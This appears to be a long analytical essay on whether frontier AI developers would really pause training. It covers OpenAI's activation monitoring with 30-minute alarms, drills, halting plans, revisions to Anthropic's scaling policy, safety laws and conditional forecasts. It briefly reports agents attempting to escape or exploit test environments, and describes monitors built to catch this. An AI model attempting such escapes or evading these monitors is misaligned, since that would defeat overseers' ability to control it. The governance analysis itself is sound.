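In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a procedure that resembles a very small drill, but with real alarms. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity at each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to more powerful systems, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of this monitoring detecting something concerning. If the problem looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the alert has the highest priority and goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

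The monitoring covers all RL training and evaluations in which models use tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Astra, it covers all tool use.

Under the rule, someone who wants to continue a training run after an alarm has half an hour to show that the alarm is false. If doubt remains, the run pauses. This is unusual, because normally the person who wants to halt a run has to argue that it is dangerous.

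News reports disagreed about how much choice OpenAI's staff have. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described OpenAI's pause as automatic. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described procedures that call for the teams to pause the run themselves, which is closer to OpenAI's own wording. An automatic cutoff would show that the machinery works, but nobody would be making a choice when it operated. Anthropic's tool is closer to an automatic cutoff. Nolan reports that it blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task, and alerts a human. That may well be the safer design, but outsiders can learn less from it about how the company's staff behave under pressure.

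Frequent small halts are better evidence of a company's ability to pause than an annual exercise. A company that deals with 50 serious alarms in a year has 50 timed records, made at all hours by whoever was on call, while an annual exercise produces only one, often with everyone prepared. The small halts could also show where the delay comes from, if the records separate the time staff spend deciding from the time it takes to stop the activity.

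Treating each halt as separate evidence of willingness to pause is misleading, because all the halts follow from one decision to adopt the rule. Once an unwilling developer has adopted it, its engineers will probably follow it about as faithfully as anyone else's, since each halt may interrupt one activity for only a few hours. If a single halt has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, an observer who starts at 40% and multiplies that ratio across 20 halts will end up 96% sure that the developer is willing to pause. But the 20 halts together may have a likelihood ratio not much higher than 1.2, which would raise the observer's estimate to about 44%. The staff who respond to the alarms are also not the people who would decide on a six-month pause.

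A better way to use the records is to compare alarms on low-value activities with alarms on valuable ones. Suppose staff dismiss 60% of alarms within the half hour when a small evaluation is at stake, but 95% when the company's most important training run is at stake. The important run may have better engineers watching it, or the staff may feel pressure to let it continue. An outside reviewer could examine a sample of the dismissed alarms to find out which, and so get some evidence about how the company behaves as the stakes rise.

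OpenAI gave no count of alarms or pauses when it announced the rule, so nobody outside the company can do this yet. It estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. The Next Web, in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, pointed out that the company hadn't disclosed what share of its total computing this applies to. OpenAI uses the extra computing whether or not anyone ever pauses anything. This is evidence that the company takes detection seriously, but detection is only part of what a pause requires.

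### Do drills predict real performance?

Other fields have rehearsed emergencies for much longer. Since 2006, Google has held a company-wide exercise called DiRT, for Disaster Recovery Testing, in which staff deliberately break live systems and keep key experts and managers from helping. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the program, described in 2012 a simulated power failure in which a data center needed to buy a lot of fuel for its backup generators. Google had a procedure for approving emergency spending, but the team didn't know where to find it, and they found a colleague who offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. A plan for pausing an AI model could fail in the same mundane way, and people who only discussed the plan might never notice the problem.

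Some of the better evidence that practice carries over to real emergencies comes from medicine. A hospital in Bristol, England, trained its maternity staff on mannequins to deal with shoulder dystocia, in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth. Draycott and colleagues reported in 2008 that the share of these births in which the baby was injured fell from 9.3% before the training to 2.3% afterward. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements at the hospital could explain part of the drop.

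Disaster planning offers a more discouraging precedent, in which a drill found the right problem but officials didn't fix it. In July 2004, American officials spent several days working through a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans. They foresaw that many residents without cars would be unable to leave. When Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later, the evacuation buses came late. For an AI company, this suggests that the second drill matters more than the first. If the evaluator in the example above returned a year later and found overlooked runs again, that would be worse news than the original failure.

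The Bristol staff had a large advantage over any AI company because they met the emergency regularly and could keep learning from real cases, while a frontier developer may go years between triggers. They also had no reason to want the procedure to fail, and neither did Google's engineers or the officials in Louisiana. These cases suggest that practice helps people do what they are already trying to do, provided that someone fixes the problems it uncovers. They offer little evidence about whether a company will try to pause when it would rather not.

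A drill might also change a company's willingness to pause. The online essay *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues that one general halt to AI development would make a later one much more likely, because people would no longer think it impossible and the systems for carrying it out would already exist. Some commenters replied that COVID-19 restrictions had given their opponents time to organize, which could make a second round harder. One commenter thought an early pause was about equally likely to help or hurt the chances of a later one. Company drills are much smaller than a general halt, but researchers who lose a day's work to an exercise they consider pointless may well argue harder against the next halt.

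### When a drill reaches willingness

A live drill is a good test of a developer's ability to pause, and cheaper kinds of drill are decent tests of it. A drill tests willingness only if the person deciding whether to pause is free to refuse and has a strong reason to.

A law requiring every frontier developer to hold a live halt each year would probably be the best way to find companies that can't stop. But a company that passes a compulsory drill has shown mainly that it obeys the law. A voluntary drill can reveal more about willingness, as long as outsiders find out who declined. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, made a related complaint about the summer pauses. Nolan quotes him as wanting "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Drills would help with verification if outside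 observers attended them and published what they saw, including any refusals.

The company also needs to have a real decision to make during the drill. In the example above, it had already agreed to a halt of about a day, so the chief executive had little left to decide on Tuesday. Suppose instead that the evaluator alone chose when training could resume, at any time from one day to three weeks later. Three weeks of idle chips would cost about $30 million, and a rival might release a better model in the meantime. The company could still pull out, and if it did so on the fourth day, observers would learn more from that than from how fast the engineers had worked on the first day.

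The belief that the danger might be real is the hardest thing for a drill to reproduce. Companies create that belief on a small scale when they send staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. A board could test its chief executive the same way, by putting simulated test results into the normal reporting channel and revealing the exercise only after the executive decides whether to pause. This drill would come closer than any other to the real decision, because the executive would have the same doubts and could make the same excuses.

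It would also be risky, because the executive might warn the government or investors on the basis of invented evidence. A determined board could probably get the evidence it wanted only once, since everyone involved would then have reason to suspect that the next alarm was invented too. If the company hesitated at a real trigger because it might be a drill, it would be less safe than if it had never held one.

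## What can a published halting plan show if the company can rewrite it?

A drill lasts a day or so, but a real pause might last six months. The company would have to decide how to pay its researchers in the fourth month, what to tell customers, and who could declare the danger over. A halting plan would record those decisions so that outsiders could later compare the company's conduct with them. No frontier developer is known to have published a complete plan. Partial ones appear in the companies' safety frameworks, which the companies can rewrite.

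### What a usable plan has to settle

A plan needs to name the person who can order a halt, and someone else who can do it if that person is unreachable or refuses. It also needs to define which runs stop. "Training of the dangerous model" leaves unclear whether small experiments on copies of the model, or the run for its successor, must stop too. The company's programmers may also be using the model every day to build other models. A plan that stopped only the largest run could let most of the research continue.

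How much a company gives up by halting a run depends largely on what it does with the idle chips. It gives up very little if it moves them to another frontier run, and it may even make money if it uses them to serve customers. During its slowdown in the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave safety and alignment work first access to its new, more secure systems. A halting plan could set that priority in advance.

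Rivals will try to hire researchers who have nothing to train during a pause, so the plan should cover what those researchers will be paid and what they will work on. Customers may have contracts that promise them newer models. Investors may be able to withhold money if the company misses a launch date, which would give them a say over the pause.

The hardest question is how long the company's money would last during a pause. Suppose a company has $10 billion in cash, spends $2 billion a month and earns $1.5 billion a month from its existing models. It loses $500 million a month, so its cash would last 20 months if its income held steady. If rivals keep releasing better models and its monthly income falls by another $150 million each month, the cash runs out after about nine months. Renting out the idle chips for $300 million a month would add less than two months, and the most likely renter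 is a rival that wants to train models on them.

The plan also has to state what the company will disclose, to whom and how soon, and what permits a restart. A condition such as "when safeguards are adequate" lets the company restart whenever it likes. A stricter condition would name the tests the model must pass and an outsider who must agree that it has passed them.

### What Anthropic planned in 2023

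Anthropic's original RSP, from September 2023, covered more of this list than its current one does. Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training", or a long delay between training and release, if either proved necessary. During a pause, it would build the missing safeguards and ensure that its business partners could keep using the models they already had. It did not specify an amount of money or a number of months.

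The restart rules were more precise. Anthropic would test a model for warning signs each time its effective computing power (a measure that also counts improvements in training methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. If a model showed a warning sign and the next level of safeguards was ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue. If they weren't ready, it would pause and investigate.

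The next step depended on the findings. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a new test, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level of danger, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put the safeguards for it in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down its weights, and executives would consider deleting them.

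From the beginning, therefore, the company could end a pause by rewriting the policy. As a safeguard against abuse, the board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

The financial promise could have become a good test of willingness to pause. A cash reserve is less of a burden to a company that expects to need it than to one that never intends to pause, as Spence's theory requires of a signal. An auditor could also check the reserve. But the promise named no figure, so nobody could say whether Anthropic had kept it, and the July 2026 version of the policy contains no similar promise.

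### What the frameworks settle now

Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and the 2025 frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all leave out the practical half of the list: where idle chips would go, how the company would keep its staff, and how long its money would last. They cover the other items with very different degrees of precision.

| Company | Who decides | What stops | What permits a restart | What it discloses |
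|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust in some cases | Development and release "as needed," in two situations that depend on rivals | A strong argument that the risk is contained, or loss of its lead; in the other situation, matching rivals' safeguards | A risk report every three to six months, with some redactions |
| OpenAI (2025) | Chief executive or a designee; the board can reverse the decision | Further development of a Critical model | Specified safeguards and security standards fit for the Critical level | Reports on capabilities and safeguards at each launch |
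| Google DeepMind (2025) | An internal governance body | General release of a model at a critical capability level | The body's approval of a written safety case | Aims to inform governments of serious, unmitigated risks |
| Meta (2025) | Company leadership, after internal review | Development of a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic threat | Implied: safeguards that reduce the risk | Model cards and research papers |
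| xAI (2025) | Staff responsible for each risk | Possibly the whole system, temporarily | A more targeted response | Informs law enforcement of imminent threats |

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it could restart without having made the model any safer. OpenAI's condition for restarting is about safety, but OpenAI decides when it has met it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI planned to publish its reports alongside each new model launch, a schedule that sets no date for reporting on a model it halts in development.

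Leaving the finances out of a plan is weak evidence against a company. If it published how many months it could survive a pause, rivals would know how long they had to outlast it, and investors might be alarmed. A company could avoid both problems by giving the figure confidentially to a regulator, so refusing to do that would be harder to excuse.

### How Anthropic's commitment changed

Anthropic used to advertise its pause commitment. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic would not consider the danger of other companies' models when deciding how dangerous its own model was. The only exception was an "extreme emergency," such as a rogue state racing toward catastrophe, and even then Anthropic said it would loosen its rules only in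 consultation with governments.

Version 2, in October 2024, widened the exception. Williams and Freund explain that it now applied if any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. Because the clause was in a footnote, many readers missed that it made all the commitments conditional. In May 2025, Anthropic was still summarizing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

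Version 3.0 removed that language on February 24, 2026. Anthropic gave several reasons. The capability thresholds turned out to be blurrier than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. With evidence this unclear, a company would find it hard to persuade others that it was time to stop.

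Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. A single company probably could not put in place alone some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need at higher levels. It cited the research organization RAND, which had concluded that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible." Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it wrote that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

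In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund describe one more reason, which I think is the most persuasive.

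Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a very expensive response, so Anthropic had an incentive not to make the finding. This suggests a way to check whether the change was sincere. If that incentive was distorting the company's judgment, Anthropic should be more willing to describe a model as dangerous in its new risk reports.

Critics mostly objected to how Anthropic had treated the people who believed the promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an April 2026 newsletter post by thezvi, argued that Anthropic had broken commitments people relied on, making later cooperation between companies and governments harder. The post quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, telling an earlier critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear." It also quotes Oliver Habryka, who recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the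 policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself bound so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. Hubinger replied that his own comment had described where the lines were and hadn't guaranteed that they would stay there.

Not all the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old rule. Habryka called it unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to drop it, but should still be held accountable for having made the promise. thezvi gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change before a release forced it to, but worried that rivals' recklessness would become an excuse for almost anything.

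Williams and Freund were negative at first but became more favorable. They saw three options for Anthropic's promise to pause: honor it and fall behind, keep it but use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly. They preferred the last, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also said that a company that blames a lack of collective action should be pushing harder for regulation than Anthropic was.

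An observer who had taken the 2023 pledge at face value should have lowered their estimate of Anthropic's willingness to pause alone, because the company had said it would not commit to doing so. How much to lower it is less clear. The change is also evidence of some honesty, since a deceitful company could have avoided the bad publicity by leaving the promise in place and relying on the footnote.

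### Promises that depend on rivals

Appendix A of the July 2026 policy sets out the commitments that remain. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

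A model meets the high bar for "highly capable" only if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress, with further acceleration likely. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

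In April 2026, after the criticism of version 3.0, Anthropic also added a statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. This gives an observer little to check, since a company can strongly consider a pause and decide against it every time.

The condition about competitors' safeguards could easily go unmet because it covers all of them. If five rivals have highly capable models and each independently has an 80% chance of producing strong evidence of good safeguards, there is only a 33% chance that all five will. With eight rivals, the chance falls to 17%. One foreign company that kept its safeguards secret would be enough to release Anthropic from this promise.

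In June 2026, Anthropic stated that it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so. A public letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. Signing a letter or announcing an expectation requires little sacrifice, so neither is much evidence of willingness to pause. And if two companies each promise to slow down only once the other has verifiably done so, neither will ever slow down, even if both are sincere. One of them has to go first, or they have to agree on a date and a way to check.

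Outsiders can show that a conditional promise was false only once its condition is met, and Anthropic itself judges whether that has happened. They still have some ways to detect a dishonest judgment. If Anthropic justifies going ahead by citing the risks that other companies' models already pose, its risk report must describe how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, and the board and the trust must approve the report. Observers could compare that account with what Anthropic tells investors and customers. A company that told investors it had a large lead, but told the public that rivals were too close for it to pause, would be misleading one of them.

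The clearest proof of bad faith would be if Anthropic kept training while several rivals stopped under outside inspection. Short of that, observers could ask the company to state in advance which rivals would have to stop, what evidence of this it would accept, and how many days after receiving that evidence it would slow down. A company willing to pause has a reason to answer, because rivals can meet precise conditions more easily, while an unwilling one would do better to keep the terms vague. A willing company also has a reason to let inspectors into its own data centers first, so that rivals can see what verification involves.

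### Telling learning from retreat

All the companies amend their frameworks, and they should, since the early versions were guesses about models that didn't exist yet. An amendment alone is weak evidence that a developer is unwilling to pause. Suppose 80% of willing developers and 90% of unwilling ones revise their pause rules over two years. An observer who was 40% sure that a developer was willing to pause would be 37% sure after a revision. But suppose the developer weakens the rule within three months of a model triggering it, and that 10% of willing developers and 40% of unwilling ones would do that. The observer's estimate would then fall from 40% to 14%.

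Timing is probably the most useful sign for that reason. A company that changes a rule while the trigger is far away doesn't yet know exactly what it would have to give up to follow the rule. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before reaching the levels where it expected the safeguards to become unaffordable, which counts in its favor. A change made just as a rule starts to apply is more suspicious. For example, Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it put the standard into effect.

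It also matters whether a revision makes the plan stronger or weaker, but this can be hard to judge. Version 3.0 weakened the promise to pause, kept the existing safeguards and added regular risk reports. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if rivals were careless, but now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind. As a result, when nobody knows what rivals are doing, the policy now favors going ahead rather than caution.

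Small changes to definitions can matter as much as a rewrite. In July 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold that makes a model "highly capable" and activates the promises in Appendix A. It clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI was greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing for other reasons. Anthropic said it wanted to detect runaway acceleration and had found that hard to define, which is a reasonable explanation. But the clarification also rules out one way the promises could have taken effect, and it was the second revision of that threshold in about three months.

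Advance notice would help outsiders object before a change took effect, but neither company guarantees it. Anthropic promises to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. In the framework it wrote to comply with the law, OpenAI promises to publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days of making them. Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the compliance framework, and a board committee receives the material ones "for oversight," which might not include a veto.

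These signs can be applied to the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which added an option to relax its requirements if a rival is careless. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the new version as having stronger requirements and clearer guidance. The timing was good, because the option was public from the start and OpenAI added it more than a year before any of its models reached Critical, but the change made the framework more flexible.

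The 2026 rewrite began closer to a trigger. On August 18, eleven days after OpenAI determined internally that Astra might be Critical, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. According to The Next Web, much of the document dated from 2023, when such risks were still theoretical. That is a fair reason to revise it. On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra Critical under the existing framework. If it had used a new and easier rule instead, the timing of the rewrite would have been suspicious.

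No replacement seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, covers sandboxes for research, monitoring of models used inside the company, and protections against misuse after release. When the new framework appears, the first things to check are whether it still includes "halt further development" and whether the conditions for restarting have become more precise or less.

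A company could make its plan stronger evidence that it would pause by limiting its own power to amend the plan. Stricter rules could take effect at once, but any weakening would have to wait six months, with no exception for a model already in training. This would remove an unwilling company's easiest way to avoid pausing, though a willing company would also lose some flexibility. The company could still repeal the waiting period unless it had put the rule in a contract with someone who would object.

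### What happened to the banks' living wills

An American law passed after the 2008 financial crisis requires the largest banks to file "living wills," which explain how the authorities could wind them up without a bailout or a panic. Regulators can reject a plan and punish a bank that doesn't fix it. In 2016 they found the plans of five big banks not credible, and later that year they restricted Wells Fargo's expansion because it had not corrected its plan. No AI company faces anything comparable for a poor halting plan.

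The bank failures of 2023 were a hard test of these plans. Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first plan in December 2022. On March 9, depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. They used an emergency exception to protect all the deposits, including those above the insurance limit, and took more than two weeks to find a buyer. In 2024, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation tightened its rules so that large banks could no longer base their plans on being sold over a weekend. A company could base its halting plan on a similarly convenient assumption, such as that safeguards will be ready within a month.

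Credit Suisse is the more worrying example. It was a much larger bank, and after years of planning the Swiss authorities were prepared to wind it up. But they judged that doing so might set off a wider crisis, so they arranged a takeover by UBS with government support instead. An AI company's board could likewise decide that a planned pause was too dangerous, especially if a rival was close behind.

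The authorities carry out a bank's living will after the bank has failed, so the bank's willingness hardly matters. An AI company would have to carry out its own halting plan while it was healthy and had strong commercial reasons to continue. The banks' experience supports requiring detailed plans that an outsider can reject, mainly to improve companies' ability to halt.

### What the law requires

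California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law also forbids materially false statements about whether the company is following the framework. It doesn't require a company to have a halting plan or to halt. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect at the start of 2027, imposes similar main duties and requires companies to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

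These laws may not cover the companies' most important promises to pause. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not its *Preparedness Framework*, as the document that satisfies California's law. The *Preparedness Framework* contains the order to halt development at the Critical level, and OpenAI describes it as sometimes going beyond the company's legal duties. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A company that broke its better-known pause commitment could therefore argue that it had complied with the only document the law covers. It is unclear whether a court would agree.

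The European Union's code of practice comes closest to a duty to stop. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are too high, they must act to reduce them, which can include keeping the model off the market. But the companies set the criteria for acceptable risk and are the first to judge whether a model meets them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

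OpenAI's compliance framework contains its version of this rule. OpenAI will not release a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is too high, and it may approve continued development and internal use if the risk is acceptable. The framework doesn't specify who would stop training runs if the risk were too high, or how long the company could wait.

Competition law makes a joint plan harder to write. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay new products could look like an agreement to limit supply. Good intentions are a poor defense under the Act. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, and ruled that such a policy choice belonged to Congress. European law has a similar prohibition but exempts agreements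 whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition and are shared with consumers.

Antitrust law gives companies a respectable reason to make separate conditional promises instead of signing a pact, so the lack of a joint plan is little evidence that they are unwilling to pause. But it is also a convenient excuse, because developers that wanted to pause together could draft a halting plan and submit it to the US Department of Justice for review. The department would then tell them whether it intended to challenge the agreement. Legislators could also grant a narrow exemption for safety pauses, and a company that lobbied against one would find it harder to blame antitrust law afterward.

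## Can forecasts registered in advance serve as a test?

A developer can't rewrite a forecast that someone else has published about it, as it could its own halting plan. For example, an analyst might publish a forecast today giving a 70% chance that a developer will pause training if one of its models crosses a certain threshold. If a model does cross it, anyone can compare the developer's conduct with the forecast. But most such conditions don't occur in any given year, and the developer often has some control over whether they do.

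### Writing a question that someone can answer

A conditional forecast needs five parts: a condition, the predicted conduct, a deadline, a judge, and a rule for turning the judge's findings into a resolution of yes, no or void. The table gives two invented questions about OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, one good and one bad.

| Part | Good question | Bad question |
|---|---|---|
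| Condition | By December 31, 2027, OpenAI or a named outside evaluator states publicly that an OpenAI model meets the threshold as worded in April 2025, or that it can't rule this out | OpenAI reaches Critical |
| Conduct | Within 14 days, OpenAI stops all training of that model and its copies for at least 30 days in a row | OpenAI pauses for safety reasons |
| Deadline | 60 days after the statement | None |
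| Judge | Three named people with no job or investment at a frontier developer, by majority vote | Whoever wrote the question |
| Resolution rule | Yes if OpenAI's statements or records show the full stop, no if they don't, void if the condition never occurs; later changes to the framework make no difference | None |

Suppose that in March 2027 OpenAI announces that it can't rule out Critical capability in a new model. It stops the main training run for nine days while it moves the work to a more secure cluster, lets several smaller runs continue, and mentions both safety and scheduling in its statement. Under the bad question, a forecaster who had given 90% could reasonably claim to be right, because OpenAI stopped a run and cited safety. One who had given 10% could just as reasonably reply that failing to rule out a capability isn't the same as reaching it, that the smaller runs never stopped,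 or that a nine-day stop to move the work isn't a pause. The answer to the good question is no, because the stop was too short and left out the smaller runs.

The good question has a strict cutoff, so a 29-day pause would also count as a no. Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving probabilities for pauses of several lengths. Someone who gives 80% for at least a week, 45% for at least 30 days and 10% for at least six months has also estimated how strongly a short pause predicts a long one.

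A measurable condition also helps. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a cybersecurity threshold that a model meets if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. An outside team could test this more easily than OpenAI's condition about "many" hardened systems.

Real forecasting questions often go wrong because it is unclear whether events have met their condition. *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, required the company to assert "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" that a system had reached the third of its AI Safety Levels. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on that level's safeguards for a model as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed them. The question then traded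 at 89% rather than near 100%, probably because some traders doubted that a precaution counted.

People can disagree about whether a predicted event happened even when large sums are at stake. *It's Not on the House*, an article by the law firm Steptoe, describes a dispute on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet real money on events. Traders had wagered millions of dollars on who would perform at the Super Bowl, then disagreed about whether what Cardi B did there counted as performing.

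### Scoring

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to grade weather forecasts. The score is (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% for a pause gets a penalty of 0.09 if the pause happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% gets 0.25 in either case.

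Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes a pause is 70% likely and reports 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Reporting either 90% or 50% would raise the expected penalty to 0.25.

Forecasts can be scored only on questions that resolve. If the condition never occurs, the question is void and no forecaster is penalized, so a forecaster can write anything about a trigger that seems certain not to occur. Forecasters therefore have the least reason to think hard about the most remote and serious triggers.

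### Twenty questions, three answers

Suppose a forecasting group writes 20 conditional questions about different triggers at different companies, and each condition has a 15% chance of occurring within the year. The group can expect only three of the questions to resolve. If the conditions are independent, there is an 18% chance that no more than one will.

Three companies' decisions can still distinguish between forecasters who disagree strongly. If one forecaster always gives a pause a 70% chance and another always gives it 30%, three independent pauses favor the first by (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. An observer who started at 50-50 between them would end up 93% confident in the first. But if one of the three companies keeps training, the ratio is only 2.3 to 1, the same as after a single pause.

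Forecasters who disagree less are much harder to tell apart. If one gives a pause a 70% chance and the other gives it 60%, it would take 17 pauses in a row to reach the same ratio of 12.7 to 1. At three answers a year, that would take more than five years, and by then the companies would probably have new chief executives and new frameworks.

The pauses also have to be independent. Two companies might stop in the same month because of the same kind of incident, or because one followed the other. Counting those as two results would overstate the evidence, as would counting every halt under OpenAI's 30-minute rule separately.

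Forecasters could get more answers by asking about frequent events, such as whether a company will delay a release by two weeks when its outside testers ask for more time. This would show who understands the companies well, but not whether the same people can predict a six-month pause.

### When the developer decides whether the condition has occurred

Voids would do little harm if they were random, but a developer that judges its own models also decides, in effect, which questions resolve. Suppose a company's model really does reach a trigger on ten occasions. The company announces the finding and pauses on the five occasions when it is ready to stop, and concludes on the other five that the model falls just short. Only five questions resolve, all as yes, so a forecaster who gave 95% each time has an almost perfect score, even though the company paused on only half the occasions when it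 should have.

The best fix is to have an outside evaluator with access to the model decide whether the condition has been met, as in the good question above. An easier one is to register a second forecast, on whether the company will declare the condition met within a certain period. If outsiders gave a declaration an 80% chance and none comes, that is some evidence that the company reached the conclusion that suited it, though the model may have been weaker than the outsiders thought.

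A developer can also void a question by rewriting the rule it refers to. A Manifold question on whether Anthropic's RSP security commitments, as of October 28, 2023, would cause it to pause for at least a month guarded against this. Oliver Habryka, the critic of Anthropic's policy, set up the question after an argument with Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic employee who had defended it. They would judge the result together, and if they disagreed, they would turn to five other people in a fixed order. If Anthropic replaced its commitments with stricter ones, Habryka would treat those as a continuation of the originals. If it changed them in other ways, he would resolve the question as no, on the grounds that the originals hadn't really mattered.

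Even this question would have resolved yes if Anthropic had paused for a month or two, made a token improvement and carried on. One trader thought that fairly likely, but gave only about a 5% chance to a pause long enough to solve the problem.

### "If the trigger is met" and "because it is met"

Forecasters may give a high chance of a pause if the trigger is met because they expect a pause for other reasons. Suppose they put the chance at 60% if a model crosses a cybersecurity threshold this year, but would have given 50% anyway because they expect a security breach to force a halt. Crossing the threshold then adds only ten points. Anyone judging whether the company's commitment has any effect needs both forecasts.

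The difference between forecasts for developers with and without a published halting plan can still mislead, because it can arise even if publishing a plan has no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 50 are willing to pause and 50 are unwilling. When a trigger comes, the willing ones pause 90% of the time and the unwilling ones 10% of the time, whether or not they have published a plan. If 40 of the willing developers and 10 of the unwilling ones publish a plan, 37 of the 50 developers with a plan would pause (74%), compared with 13 of the 50 without one (26%).

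Accurate forecasters would report 74% and 26%, and an insurer could use those figures directly to decide which companies to cover. But in this example a law requiring halting plans would add no pauses, so a legislator would be wrong to conclude from the same figures that it would nearly triple the number.

Economists have studied the problem because some of them would like to use forecasts to make decisions. Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in the late 1990s. People trade on what would happen under each option, and the decision maker picks the option with the best forecast. The market cancels all trades on the other options. Othman and Sandholm showed in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) that this can reward dishonesty, because a trader who gets an option rejected by making its forecast look worse will never be proved wrong about it.

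Chen, Kash and colleagues found a demanding remedy in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (2011). The decision maker has to give every option some chance of being chosen, and results from unlikely choices have to count for more. If an option had a 5% chance, its payoffs would be multiplied by 20. Choosing at random also helps separate what happens because an option is chosen from what merely happens when it is chosen, as it does in a medical trial.

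A regulator could make smaller decisions at random, such as which five of ten developers have to file a halting plan this year and which five next year, but nobody should decide at random whether a dangerous model keeps training. With so few companies, a comparison of the two groups would be rough, but random selection would avoid comparing careful developers with the rest.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

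Executives can read forecasts about themselves. A chief executive who sees that outsiders put the chance of a pause at 20% might pause partly to embarrass them, or might decide not to pause, thinking that nobody expects one and so nobody will complain.

Investors also read these forecasts. On October 10, 2026, Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet with cryptocurrency, posted that its traders saw a 40% chance of Anthropic pausing AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) warned that investors in AI infrastructure couldn't ignore the figure. The post didn't define a pause, so it could have meant anything from stopping one run for a day to stopping all training. An investor alarmed by the forecast might press the company not to pause, which would make the forecast less likely to come true.

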